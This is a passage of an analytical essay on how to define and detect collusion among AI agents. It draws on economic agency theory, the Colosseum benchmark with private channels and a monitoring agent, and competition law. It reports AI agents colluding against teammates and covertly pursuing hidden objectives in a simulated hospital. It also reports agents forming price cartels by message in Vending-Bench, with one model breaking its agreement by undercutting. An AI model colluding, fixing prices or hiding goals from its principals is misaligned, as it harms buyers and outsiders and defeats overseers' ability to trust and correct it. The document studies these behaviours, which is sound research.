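Foxabbott and colleagues wanted a definition that did not depend on intentions. Rose and colleagues argue that U reintroduces intentions because it presupposes that each agent has known incentives, and they doubt that language models have coherent and consistent utilities.

In the standing example, whether A's favour to B is collusive can depend on how A's utility is defined. Suppose that B gives A nothing in return. If A's utility is the score its principal gives it, A loses 2 and the favour is not collusive. If A also values B's success at half the value of its own, A gains 0.5 × 5 − 2 = 0.5, and the same favour is collusive if C loses anything. An investigator would therefore have to know how much A values B's success to judge whether C's loss resulted from collusion.

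One way to measure joint gain is to count the points or money the agents receive and ignore what they value, as Zeng and Rudzicz did. This works well enough when agents trade or set prices for profit, but less well when they help out of habit, as the agents in FavorBench seem to have done, because points are then a poor measure of what the helper wants.

Rose and colleagues also object to fixed lists of colluders and victims, because agents can change roles during a game. Suppose that A and B use the queue program on Monday at C's expense, B and C use it on Tuesday at A's expense, and A and C use it on Wednesday at B's expense. Each agent gains 3 twice and loses 10 once, for a total of −4. Nobody has gained over the three days, so nobody counts as a colluder under the definition, although two agents would on each single day. Comparing gains and losses over a shorter period would solve this,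 but somebody has to choose the period.

Another objection is that the definition is unfair to helpers who don't know about the harm. If B pays A to raise a shared limit, and neither realises that C's service will fail, the definition still counts this as collusion. The best reply is that the definition is meant to identify harm so that someone can stop it, and that blame is a separate matter, since C needs its service restored whether or not A and B knew it would fail.

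Excusing ignorance would also be risky, because whoever offers agents a harmful tool can choose how to describe it. When Zeng and Rudzicz described their private channel as unfair to the other players, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted it in 6% of trials and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. When they described the same channel neutrally, both models accepted it every time. Zeng and Rudzicz point out that an adversary has no reason to mention the unfairness.

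That reply does not cover agents that never coordinated, and calling their behavior collusion is too broad a use of the word. Two drivers who don't know of each other may each find the same quicker route to work and slow down a third who already uses it. The two gain and the third loses, so their new joint policy is weakly collusive. If neither could then save time by changing back, and the old routes were also an equilibrium, it would be strongly collusive.

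### Adding communication and dropping utility

Rose and colleagues' revised definition is meant to exclude such coincidences. Under it, a group of two or more agents colludes at a given time if three conditions hold:

- **Communication.** All members have communicated with one another by then. They may have done so through intermediaries or by observing one another's past actions.
- **Harmful action.** The communication leads every member to act in a way that harms another agent or an outside party.
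- **Causality.** Without the communication, the members would not have acted that way.

An outside party, such as the platform's operator, decides which actions are harmful, so nobody needs to calculate utilities. It is enough that at least one party outside the group is worse off at the time. Rose and colleagues cite the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which plainly harmed Hugging Face and left none of the participating agents worse off, though it is hard to say whether they gained. Adding Hugging Face to the older definition as a player with no moves, like C in the queue example, would make it a victim but would not show that the agents had gained.

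The revision would also cover agents that spoiled a third agent's work without benefiting, as the colluders in *Cleanup* may have done. It fits the standing example less neatly because it requires every member of the group to take a harmful action. If B only asks for help and A alone changes the queue, the two have colluded only if the operator counts B's request as an action.

The causality condition is the hardest to check because it requires rerunning events without the messages. Rose and colleagues therefore use a weaker working version in which the communication and the harmful actions need only occur together. If A and B exchange messages about a software update and then each delays C for unrelated reasons, they may count as colluders under this version.

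The first condition is also broader than it looks. If observing past actions counts as communication, the two drivers might meet it after seeing each other on the road a few times, and so might rival sellers that only watch each other's prices. This breadth matters little if the causality condition also applies, because drivers who would have taken the quicker route anyway are not colluding. Without the causality condition, the drivers could count as colluders if the operator judged their choice of route harmful.

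Relying on an operator also leaves the baseline problem for the operator to solve. If C loses 1, the operator has to decide whether a short delay is a harm or a normal part of sharing a queue. An operator whose own agents benefit from the arrangement may be slow to call it harmful, and C may know nothing about the decision.

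## Collusion as departure from the principal's objective

A factory inspector who takes money to overlook faulty parts has wronged the factory's owner, even if a later check catches every faulty part and no customer loses anything. The owner hired him to report faults, and he agreed with the worker who made the parts not to report them. On this view, agents collude when they coordinate to do something other than what their principals assigned them, whether or not an outsider is worse off.

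### Side deals that cost the principal

The standard economic model of employment in the early 1980s had two parties, a principal and an agent. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) added a supervisor between them, and Tirole published the finished model in 1986. In his example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and the owner sees only that the parts arrive. The supervisor tests a sample and reports how many were faulty. If the supervisor's wage is fixed, he gains nothing by lying, so the owner can rely on his reports and pay the worker less when the reported number is high.

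This arrangement fails if the worker can secretly reward the supervisor. Bad reports cost the worker money, so both can gain if the supervisor reports no faults and they split the money the worker saves. Tirole showed that if the owner has no other evidence of quality, she would do better not to hire a supervisor, whatever the wage.

The owner is better off if the supervisor can hide evidence but can't invent it, because she can then pay him for what he finds. Suppose the worker would lose 10 if a fault were reported, so he would give up as much as 10 for the supervisor's silence. He offers favours, such as covering the supervisor's shifts, and the benefit to the supervisor is only 80% of what the worker gives up. Silence is worth at most 0.8 × 10 = 8 to the supervisor, so the owner must pay him at least 8 for an honest report. More generally, if the worker would give up as much as S and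 a fraction k reaches the supervisor, the reward must be at least kS.

The owner can recover some of this by lowering the supervisor's basic wage. If the supervisor finds a fault in one inspection out of four, the reward averages 2 per inspection. A supervisor who didn't mind an uncertain income would accept a wage cut of 2, so rewarding honesty would cost the owner nothing extra. One who prefers steady pay would accept only a smaller cut. The possibility of a side deal can therefore reduce the owner's profit even if her rewards prevent one.

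She could instead make the side deal less valuable. Halving the worker's penalty to 5 would reduce the necessary reward to 4, but it would also give the worker less reason to be careful. She could also move supervisors to new posts before they get to know the workers. If that meant only 30% of the worker's 10 reached the supervisor, a reward of 3 would be enough. Tirole argued that long relationships help people enforce side deals, much as the prospect of meeting again sustains help in the repeated donation game. He thought this might explain why organisations hire outside consultants, move civil servants around, and often rely on impersonal rules instead of a supervisor's judgement.

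The fraction k may change when the owner changes the penalty. In *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort derive the cost of making a side deal instead of assuming it, and find it depends partly on how much is at stake and how accurate the supervision is.

The worker might also pay the supervisor not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes this from an agreement to misreport what the supervisor has found. In the example, the worker expects to lose 10 in one inspection out of four, so he would pay up to 2.5 to avoid each inspection, of which 2 would reach the supervisor. If inspecting takes effort worth 0.5 to the supervisor, a reward of 8 in one inspection out of four leaves him with an average of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 per inspection, which is less than the 2 he could get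 in favours for not looking. The reward would have to be at least 10 to keep him inspecting.

Tirole's evidence that supervisors cover for workers came mostly from Michel Crozier, a French sociologist who studied an accounting office in Paris and the state tobacco monopoly. Crozier found that foremen usually sided with their employees and that it was hard to get reliable information from them. This fits the model, but loyalty or a wish to avoid conflict would explain it too.

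### Side deals that help the principal

Employers often want workers to cooperate. In *Incentives to Help in Multi-Agent Situations*, Itoh (1991) analysed what an employer should reward when workers can divide their effort between their own tasks and helping others. He found that the employer should want either strict specialisation or substantial teamwork, rather than a little help.

*Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations* (Itoh, 1991) explains why teamwork can be worth paying for. Suppose that each of two tasks takes 4 units of effort, and that a worker's strain from a task is the square of the effort they put into it. A worker who does a task alone has a strain of 16. Two workers who put in 2 units each have a strain of 4 each, or 8 in total, so the employer can pay them less for the same work. This requires strain to build up separately for each task, as it might with monotonous work.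 If strain depended on a worker's total effort, sharing both tasks would save nothing.

To get worker A to help with worker B's task, the employer has to tie some of A's pay to how that task turns out. A then bears the risk of B's bad luck, and each may be tempted to leave the work to the other. These drawbacks may outweigh the benefit of a small amount of help.

In that example the employer arranges the help herself, which Itoh calls *induced cooperation*. In his *delegated cooperation*, the workers make their own side deal and the employer profits from it.

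Suppose A and B have separate tasks whose output varies with luck, and their employer can't see how hard they work. She pays each of them 40p for every £1 of his own output. Each would accept 80p less for steady pay, so she has to pay £1.60 more in total to make up for the risk. Suppose she instead pays each of them 20p for every £1 that either produces. If their luck is unrelated, one worker's bad week will often coincide with the other's good one. The variance of each worker's pay halves, and in Itoh's model so does the amount he would give up for certainty, which saves her 80p in total.

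If A and B acted separately, they would now work less, because each keeps only 20p of the £1 he produces. But if they can watch each other, they can agree to work as hard as before, because together they still get 40p. The employer gets the same work for 80p less. She has to anticipate their agreement when she sets their pay, but she doesn't need to see it.

The deal is less useful to her when the workers share their luck, as two umbrella sellers in one town do. She can then cancel out the effect of the weather by paying each man for how much better he does than the other. That leaves them no reason to cooperate, and if they can affect each other's sales, it gives each a motive to sabotage the other. As Itoh reports, Holmström and Milgrom (1990) showed in *Regulating trade among agents* that side deals benefit the principal only if the correlation between the two agents' luck is below some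 threshold. With the numbers above, the threshold is 0.5.

Tirole's supervisor and these two workers differ mainly in how they use what they know. The owner pays the supervisor to provide information, and his side deal keeps it from her. Each worker knows how hard the other is working, which the employer cannot observe, and their side deal uses that knowledge to get her work done. If they could see only what she sees, they could only insure each other against bad luck, and Itoh shows that this never benefits her.

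Even when workers know each other's work well, their side deal helps the employer only if their luck is mostly separate and each one's pay rises with the other's success. When they share tasks, it also helps if they find effort about equally burdensome and have similar attitudes to risk, because they then prefer to divide the work much as she would. In the simplest case, where the workers are similar and their tasks and luck are unrelated, she gains nothing from measuring each worker's output separately, so she doesn't need a supervisor for this who could be bribed.

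These results assume that workers keep every promise they make to each other, which Itoh acknowledges is extreme. In theory, an employer could do even better by asking each worker to report on the other, provided they had no side deal and she could write a contract about something as vague as effort. Itoh thinks such contracts are often impossible. The 80p saving also exists only because people dislike an uncertain income. It disappears if a software agent is indifferent to variation in its score, although agents that can check one another's work may still be useful to a principal in other ways.

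According to Mookherjee's survey *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives* (2006), the possibility that agents will collude typically widens the range of circumstances in which no other arrangement works better for the principal than delegating decisions to them.

### The case for judging by the assignment

These models are a good reason to judge a side deal by its effect on the principal's objective. Secrecy and the mere existence of a deal are poor guides, because both pairs have a deal and the two workers may keep theirs as private as the supervisor keeps his. *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* similarly defines collusion among AI agents as an agent's failure to keep to its assigned role because of its interaction with other agents.

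The best argument for this view is that an agent usually gets its power to help or harm from its principal. The supervisor can approve parts only because the owner put him in charge of inspecting them. If he uses that position for something else, she can't trust the inspections, whether or not her customers are harmed. A company that runs a thousand software agents depends on such trust even more, because nobody can watch them all.

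The assignment also provides a baseline, because a principal has often written down what she wants before anything goes wrong. The definition based on victims requires someone to decide what to compare the victim's loss with. If two bakers ask their employees to share an oven, the employees who do so haven't colluded, however many customers a third baker loses. Defining collusion as departure from the principal's objective also covers agents that wreck a shared project and gain nothing by it, which the victim-based definition leaves out.

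The two definitions also disagree about a single favour between agents. Suppose A gives up 2 so that B gains 5, and B never repays it. Under the victim definition this isn't collusion, because no outsider is affected. Under the definition in this section, it isn't collusion either if A and B work for one company that wants the highest total, because the company gains 3. But if they work for different companies and coordinated the favour without permission, A's company has lost 2 and may reasonably object.

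### Measuring a coalition's shortfall

*Colosseum*, a framework built mainly by researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, turns this view into a measurement. Each agent in a team controls some of the decisions, and the team has a joint objective F_n, which adds up everyone's rewards. Let x* be the best set of choices for that objective. Let x_S be the choices that a coalition S of at least two agents makes, and x_−S the baseline choices of everyone else. For any Δ above 0, the coalition is *Δ-collusive* if

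F_n(x*) − F_n(x_S, x_−S) ≥ Δ.

In words, the coalition's choices leave the team at least Δ short of what it could have achieved. The best outcome is often impossible to find, so in practice x* stands for what the same team achieves under normal conditions, without collusion.

The coalition may be pursuing a hidden objective F_c, such as its own members' combined score. If it gives that objective a weight of λ, it acts as though it were maximising

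F_λ = (1 − λ)F_n + λF_c.

An auditor uses λ to describe how far the models' behaviour has moved from the assignment; the models don't calculate it themselves. At a λ of 0, a model pursues only the team's objective, and at 1 it pursues only the hidden one.

If A and B both used the program that let them trade places in the computing queue, each gained 3 and C lost 10. Suppose, for example, that all three work for a company whose objective is their combined gain, and that the hidden objective is the combined gain of A and B alone. Using the program is worth −4 to the company and 6 to the pair, so F_λ is −4(1 − λ) + 6λ, or 10λ − 4.

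| Weight λ on the hidden objective | F_λ if both stay out | F_λ if both use the program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −2 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 6 |

The pair uses the program once λ is above 0.4, and the company then falls 4 short. Raising λ further does not increase the damage, because the pair has only one harmful option.

If C lost only 1, the company would gain 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 from the program. The pair should then use it even at a λ of 0, although doing so would still be collusion under the victim definition.

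### Nineteen models with a private channel

*Colosseum* tested whether agents would form coalitions without encouragement by giving two randomly chosen agents in each group a private channel in addition to the public one. Nobody suggested that they collude, and the instructions presented both channels the same way. In one simulated workplace, the agents play software engineers who discuss a list of tasks and then choose at most one each. The team scores more when its members complete urgent tasks that suit their skills, and it loses points when two of them choose the same task.

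The researchers measured the agents' actions and messages separately. An agent's *regret* is the difference between what it scored and the most it could have scored, given what the others did. The *coalition advantage* is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's. If the others each missed out on 5 points and each member of the pair on 2, the advantage is 3. GPT-5.4 scored the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. On a sample of 36 conversations that three people also rated, its scores agreed with theirs about as well as theirs agreed with one another.

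The researchers compared nineteen models with and without the private channel. They also ran a version in which they told the pair to maximise its own combined score.

| Change from having no private channel | Private channel only | Private channel and an instruction to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Collusion score rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

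The figure of 11 models is weak evidence that the private channel had an effect, because it counts any increase, however small, and about half the models would show one by chance if the channel had no effect. Averaged across all nineteen, the advantage, which reflects what the agents did, rose by 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could well be zero. The collusion score, which reflects what the agents wrote, rose reliably, by 0.51, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71.

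Even the change in what the agents said may be fairly innocent. In one private message, an agent told another which task it was taking, suggested a suitable task for its partner and proposed that they avoid duplicates, as a good colleague might. On the simplest of the three scoring scales, a score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, so an average rise of half a point doesn't necessarily indicate collusion. The pair could also communicate more than before, so the experiment can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of extra communication.

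One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did change its behaviour. When the researchers ran it 50 times instead of 10, the private channel increased its coalition advantage by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They had chosen this model because it already showed a large effect, and they treat the result as exploratory. A summary of an April 2026 seminar on *Colosseum* described most models as susceptible to collusion when they have a secret channel, a stronger claim than these results support.

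Some agents planned to collude and then didn't, which the researchers call *collusion on paper*. For example, two copies of Kimi-K2-Instruct instructed to favour each other made little use of their opportunities to do so. To check whether other agents had taken the best tasks first, the researchers let the pair choose before everyone else. This made no significant difference, and the pair didn't take the better tasks available to them.

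Defining collusion as a shortfall seems to describe the damage correctly, but it misses plans that fail. Under that definition, these two agents didn't collude, because their plan did the team no harm. But a bank manager would want to know that two cashiers had planned a theft, even if no money was missing. A plan that fails because the agents are clumsy may succeed with more capable ones, so an auditor has good reason to read the agents' messages as well as measure the losses.

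Reading agents' private messages can also prevent harm. The researchers had a monitor read the private channel and report any coordination about tasks to the whole group. With GPT-5.4-mini agents instructed to favour the pair, the average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. The monitor was a copy of the same model, but it reported what it found, as the owner in Tirole's factory wanted her supervisor to do, and the pair had no way to bribe it to keep quiet.

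### Mistakes and harmless departures

In *Colosseum*, the verbal definition of collusion requires a coalition to coordinate, but the formula tests only whether the coalition's choices caused a shortfall. The formula therefore counts any pair of agents whose honest mistake causes a shortfall as collusive. For example, it does not distinguish two agents that choose the same task by accident from two that do so on purpose, because both pairs harm their team equally.

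An auditor can address this by comparing many runs. Honest mistakes happen with or without a private channel, so they should largely cancel out when the auditor subtracts one average from the other. The auditor can also check who lost, since honest mistakes don't particularly tend to favour the pair. This works well in an experiment but not for a single incident at a company, where nobody can replay the day without the private channel. Colluders also don't always come out ahead. In some of the *persuasion* tests, where the pair tried to talk others out of good tasks, both members went for the same task and ended up with more than twice their usual regret. From the results alone, their failed collusion would look like an honest mistake.

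A coalition can also depart from its assignment without causing a shortfall. In a simulated hospital, the researchers told some coalitions to benefit themselves while leaving the overall result unchanged. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of distributing supplies usually managed this, and the hospital did about as well as it did with honest agents. An auditor who measured only the hospital's loss would have missed that these agents were secretly pursuing a goal outside their assignment. To account for such cases, the researchers let an auditor measure coalition advantage instead.

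Whether the hospital's managers should care depends on why the agents behaved as they did. If two nurses quietly arrange their shifts so that both get Sundays off and every patient is looked after, most managers wouldn't call it collusion. They might call it collusion if two agents do no harm today because their plan includes staying hidden.

### Incomplete instructions

A principal never writes down everything she wants. The favours in FavorBench bypassed the usual review, but the agents' instructions didn't cover such favours, so it is hard to show that the agents departed from their assignment.

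Reading the principal's instructions literally would make this problem worse, because help that nobody assigned would look like collusion. The two workers who agree to keep each other working hard would be suspect, even though their employer benefits. So would an agent that repairs a broken file outside its task because everyone's work depends on it.

A defender of the definition can reply that the test is the principal's objective, not the exact words of her instructions. A sensible employee fills gaps in a manager's instructions by considering their purpose, and an agent can do the same. People usually treat such cases this way, and it is the better reading of the definition. But it makes a written baseline less useful, because an investigator has to work out what the principal would have wanted. The principal may not know, or may decide only after seeing the outcome.

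Departure from the principal's objective is also easier to judge when all the agents share one objective. *Colosseum* gives every team a joint score, but agents that belong to different companies have no such score, so an investigator has to check each agent against its own principal's objective, and the answers may differ. If agent A uses its company's computing time to help agent B because B asked, A has departed from its assignment, while B may have carried out its own very well.

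### Agents ordered to collude

The most serious difficulty with this definition is that agents may collude because their principals told them to. Suppose two shops each make a profit of 5 when they compete. If both raise their prices, each makes 8, and their customers lose 10. The owners order their pricing agents to keep prices high together, and the agents obey. The agents haven't departed from their principals' objective, so by this definition they aren't colluding, even though their customers are the victims of an ordinary cartel.

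Even more strangely, if the agents disobeyed and broke up the cartel, they would count as colluders until they rejoined it. Suppose they agreed with each other to compete because they had been trained to treat customers fairly. The owners' combined profit would fall from 16 to 10, a shortfall of 6.

One reply is that the owners are colluding and the agents are only their instruments, like a telephone two managers use to agree on a price. This convincingly explains who deserves the blame, but an investigator who examined only the agents would find them working as intended. The reply also doesn't settle what an agent should do when its owner orders it to collude.

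Another reply is to treat the law, or the public, as a further source of assignments. An agent that obeyed an order to fix prices would then be departing from a rule that ranks above its owner's wishes. This makes price-fixing count as collusion, as expected, but only because somebody has already decided that price-fixing is wrong, so the idea of departing from an assignment explains little of the result.

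It may be better to limit the definition to principals who want to know whether their own agents are doing their jobs. *Colosseum* has roughly this scope, since it studies teams that are supposed to cooperate and distinguishes its work from research on collusion in markets. The definition works well for a hospital or a software company checking its own agents, but a customer who suspects two shops of fixing their prices needs a different one.

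An order to collude is at least evidence against the owners. But they may have told their agents only to maximize profit, and the agents may have arrived at the high price by themselves. In that case, the owners gave no improper order, and the agents did what they were asked. If the owners had added "within the law", price-fixing would depart from the assignment wherever it is illegal, but the law may not forbid a high price that the agents reached without any agreement.

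## Collusion as agreement: competition law and pricing agents

Two petrol stations stand on opposite sides of a road. Each owner can see the other's price and expects the other to match any cut within the hour. Neither cuts, so drivers pay more than they would if the owners competed hard. In the United States and the European Union, the owners have usually done nothing illegal. If they had agreed on the same price by telephone, they would have formed a cartel, and in the United States they could go to prison. The drivers lose the same amount in both cases, but a violation of competition law also requires some contact or understanding between the sellers.

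### The legal tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the good and bad effects of most agreements, but they treat price-fixing between competitors as illegal in itself. A prosecutor doesn't have to show that the price was unreasonable or even that the plan worked. The Act allows fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual.

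An agreement between sellers need not be written. In *American Tobacco* (1946), the Supreme Court held that a "meeting of minds" was enough, but in *Theatre Enterprises* (1954) it held that charging the same price does not prove one. In *Brooke Group* (1993), it described how a few large firms may come to share monopoly power by recognising their common interest, and called this process "not in itself unlawful". Courts therefore look for *plus factors*, facts that make an agreement more likely than independent choice. Examples are a meeting shortly before prices rose, or a price rise that would have lost a seller money if its rivals had not followed.

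Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements between firms, decisions by trade associations, and *concerted practices* that restrict competition. In a 1972 case about dye manufacturers, the EU's Court of Justice said that firms engage in a concerted practice when they knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. This requires less than an agreement. Telling a rival your future prices at a private meeting can be enough, even if the rival promises nothing. But the Court has also held that firms may adapt intelligently to what their rivals do. In a 1993 case about wood pulp, it ruled that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them.

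Article 101 also exempts some agreements that improve production or distribution, provided that consumers get a fair share of the benefit and some competition remains. The agreement between the two bakers who shared an oven and cut their prices might well qualify. An agreement is necessary for a breach but not always sufficient.

### Why the law asks for an agreement

If a judge could punish the petrol station owners for their high prices alone, she would have to tell them what to do differently. They can't stop seeing each other's signs, and an owner who ignored the price across the road would be running the business badly. Donald Turner, a Harvard law professor who later ran the US Justice Department's antitrust division, made this argument in 1962. A court could order the owners to charge less, but it would then have to decide how much less and revise the figure whenever costs changed.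 An order not to telephone each other is much easier to write and obey.

Identical prices are also poor evidence of wrongdoing. If the wholesale price of petrol rises by 5p, both stations will probably raise their prices by about 5p, whether or not they are competing. In a highly competitive market, sellers of identical goods have to charge nearly the same price because buyers would desert anyone who charged more. A rule against parallel prices would catch many of these sellers, and it would be especially unfair to imprison people under a rule they couldn't tell they were breaking.

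A ban on agreements also targets the communication that helps cartels work. Talking lets sellers quickly settle questions they might not otherwise be able to answer, such as which price to aim for, how to divide the customers, and whether a rival's price cut is an attack or a mistake.

The American judge and scholar Richard Posner disagreed in 1969, arguing that a seller that raises its price and waits for others to follow has in effect made an offer, which the others accept by matching the new price. On that view, the law should cover tacit collusion too. Turner's objection is also weaker when software sets the price, because an engineer can change a program so that it no longer responds to a rival's price cut with a price war, whereas nobody can make an owner forget the sign across the road. Joseph Harrington, an economist who studies cartels, proposed in 2018 that the law prohibit certain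 pricing algorithms based on how they behave, since investigators can feed a program different prices and see how it responds.

### How a cartel holds together

Suppose two shops sell the same bottled water, which costs them £1 a bottle. Each day, 60 people would pay up to £3 for a bottle and another 40 would pay up to £2. If the shops compete without restraint, the price falls to about £1. The shops then make almost no profit, and the buyers gain about £160 a day (60 × £2 + 40 × £1), which is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they actually pay.

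A single owner of both shops would charge £3 and make £120 a day from 60 customers. At £2, the owner would sell 100 bottles but make only £100. If two separate owners each charge £3 and split the customers, they make £60 each.

Either shop can cheat by charging £2.99. It then takes all 60 customers and makes almost £120 that day. Suppose that the other shop responds by cutting its price to cost, and that neither ever makes a profit again. Let π be the monopoly profit, here £120, and let δ be the *discount factor*, the value today of £1 of profit expected one day later. Holding the price is at least as good as cheating when

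(π/2)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = π/[2(1 − δ)] ≥ π,

which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1/2.

If the discount factor δ is at least a half, earning half the monopoly profit forever is therefore worth at least as much as earning all of it once. The discount factor reflects both impatience and the chance that the market will close. If only the chance of closure matters, δ equals the continuation probability w.

The same calculation made mutual help worthwhile in the repeated donation game, where the condition was w ≥ c/b. If b is the π that a cheat gets once, and c is the π/2 that a shop gives up by not cheating, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/2. Each shop does the other a favour by not undercutting it, giving up £60 today because it expects the same restraint tomorrow. The games differ slightly, because an undercut shop earns nothing while a helper that gets no help in return loses c, but this payoff doesn't affect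 the condition.

The buyers are the outsiders. At £3 the shops together gain £120 a day and the buyers lose £160. The £40 difference is the loss to the 40 people who would have paid £2 for water that costs £1 to supply, and who now go without. The calculation is the same whether or not the owners spoke to each other, so it can't distinguish an illegal cartel from two shops that learned separately not to cut prices.

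With n equal sellers, each gets π/n instead of π/2, and the condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Three sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.67 and eight need 0.875, so larger cartels are harder to sustain. Slower detection of cheating also makes cartels harder to sustain. If the other shop takes k days to notice, the cheating shop collects the whole profit for k days, and the condition for two shops becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/2. With a daily discount factor of 0.9, two shops can sustain the high price only if they notice cheating within six days.

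If a pricing program checks its rival's price every minute, a rival that undercuts it profits for only a minute before the program can respond. This makes a shared high price very easy to sustain, but it doesn't explain how two programs would arrive at that price to begin with. Experiments have tested whether they can do so without communicating.

### Pricing agents with and without messages

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites a simulation by Calvano and co-authors (2020) as an example of collusion between pricing algorithms. The programs used Q-learning, which estimates from experience how well each action will pay. They consistently learned to charge more than competitive sellers would, although they couldn't communicate and nobody had programmed them to collude. When the researchers forced one program to cut its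 price, the other punished it for a while, and then both returned to a high price. But the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice. Fish and co-authors (2024) found that GPT-4, a language model with no such practice, also reached high prices without communicating, and that small changes in its instructions affected the prices.

Newer tests have often let agents write to one another. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench in which a model manages a vending-machine business for a year. The model starts with $500 and instructions to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location.

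In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 competed there against Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Inc. reported that Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel by message, telling one rival that it was already coordinating with the business run by GPT-5.2 and proposing prices of $2.50 and $3.00. The price of water rose to $3, according to Futurism, and Opus 4.6 noted that its "pricing coordination worked". If people had sent these messages on behalf of real companies, a court would easily find an agreement.

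Nobody had told the agents to fix prices. AI Engineer's (2026) summary of a talk by Andon Labs co-founder Petersson explains that an ordinary business objective can make misconduct attractive, much as a person who gets away with tax fraud ends up with more money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, the gap may be partly due to chance. In the Arena, Fable 5 was the only one of three models to propose fixing prices.

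An agreement to fix prices doesn't guarantee that buyers pay the agreed price. In a test reported in July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing drinks machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for their drinks. According to Reece (2026), relaying a TechCrunch account, Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 and then immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

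The cartel condition shows why undercutting was tempting. Suppose the three machines sell 30 bottles a day in total and every buyer chooses the cheapest. If all three charge $2.15, each makes 10 × $0.65 = $6.50 a day. If Sol alone charges $2.14, it sells all 30 bottles and makes 30 × $0.64 = $19.20. Over the whole test, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Opus 5 broke agreements 11 times, Sol twice and Kimi K3 once. Opus 5 also finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

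The offence under section 1 is the agreement, which the three had as soon as the others accepted, so Sol's cheating would not have been a defence in a US court. On the view that collusion requires joint gain at an outsider's expense, Sol's cartel would count only if all its members gained, and it is doubtful that the two Sol undercut did. The legal test is easier to apply here, since an investigator could find the agreement in the emails without working out who profited.

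Section 1 of the Sherman Act would not have covered Sol's email if the others had refused, because it does not cover attempts. In 1982 the head of American Airlines telephoned the head of Braniff, a rival, and proposed that both raise their fares by 20%. Braniff's head recorded the call and did not agree. The government had to sue under section 2, which covers attempts to monopolise, and an appeals court allowed the case to proceed.

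*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, compared agents that could write to one another with agents that couldn't. Three to eight agents played a *Bertrand* game, where sellers of the same product compete on price and buyers prefer the cheapest. Each agent paid a wholesale price of 10 and aimed to maximise its own profit.

With a private channel, the agents began to collude almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. In round 1, one agent warned that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. Dividing up a market is also a classic offence. In 2025 the European Commission fined the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for taking part in a cartel. Idowu and colleagues note that the companies divided up territories, exchanged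 sensitive information and agreed not to hire each other's staff.

When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too. This result is more troubling for the law because nobody sent a message or promised anything, and the agents only read prices that any buyer could see.

The evidence for it is weaker, however. Agents with identical costs would also charge identical prices, at or just above 10, if they competed hard. The match shows collusion only if the price stayed well above that level, and Anthropic does not report the price. Agents built on the same model also tend to behave alike. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a software branch the same name. Some of the price-matching could come from this similarity, although the public board let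 agents follow one another deliberately.

| Experiment | Could the agents exchange messages? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Calvano and co-authors, 2020 | No | High prices after long practice |
| Fish and co-authors, 2024 | No | High prices |
| Vending-Bench Arena, February 2026 | Yes | Price cartel |
| Vending-Bench, July 2026 | Yes, by email | Price agreements, often broken |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Yes, privately | Minimum prices agreed by round 3 |
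| Anthropic, August 2026 | No, but they saw public prices | Prices matched to the penny |

The experiments by Calvano and Fish remain the clearest evidence that programs can reach high prices without agreeing, because both measured prices against a competitive level. The 2026 experiments show that current models readily form ordinary cartels when they can talk to one another. Existing law can handle these cartels more easily, although a court would still have to decide whether an agreement between two programs is an agreement between the companies that own them.

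### Whose agreement is it?

People can explicitly agree to use software to fix prices. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters online, pleaded guilty in the United States to agreeing with other sellers to coordinate their prices through pricing algorithms. His case was simple because the sellers had agreed before the programs ran.

In Vending-Bench, the agents made the agreement themselves. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm like an employee or outside consultant under a firm's direction or control, so the firm can't escape liability by saying that a program chose the price. Under that approach, a company whose agent emailed a rival about a minimum price would be in much the same position as one whose sales manager did. US law also holds companies responsible for what employees do in the course of their work, even against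 instructions. Extending that rule to software is a natural step, though a defendant could argue that a program has no mind and so can't have a meeting of minds.

Liability can also depend on what a firm knew. In *Eturas* (2016), the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian travel-booking system whose administrator had sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts. An agency that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part unless it objected publicly, reported the cap or produced other evidence to rebut the presumption. The presumption did not apply to an agency that had never seen the message. The 2023 guidelines make it risky for an owner to rely on this distinction by leaving its agent's correspondence unread.

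### Shared pricing software

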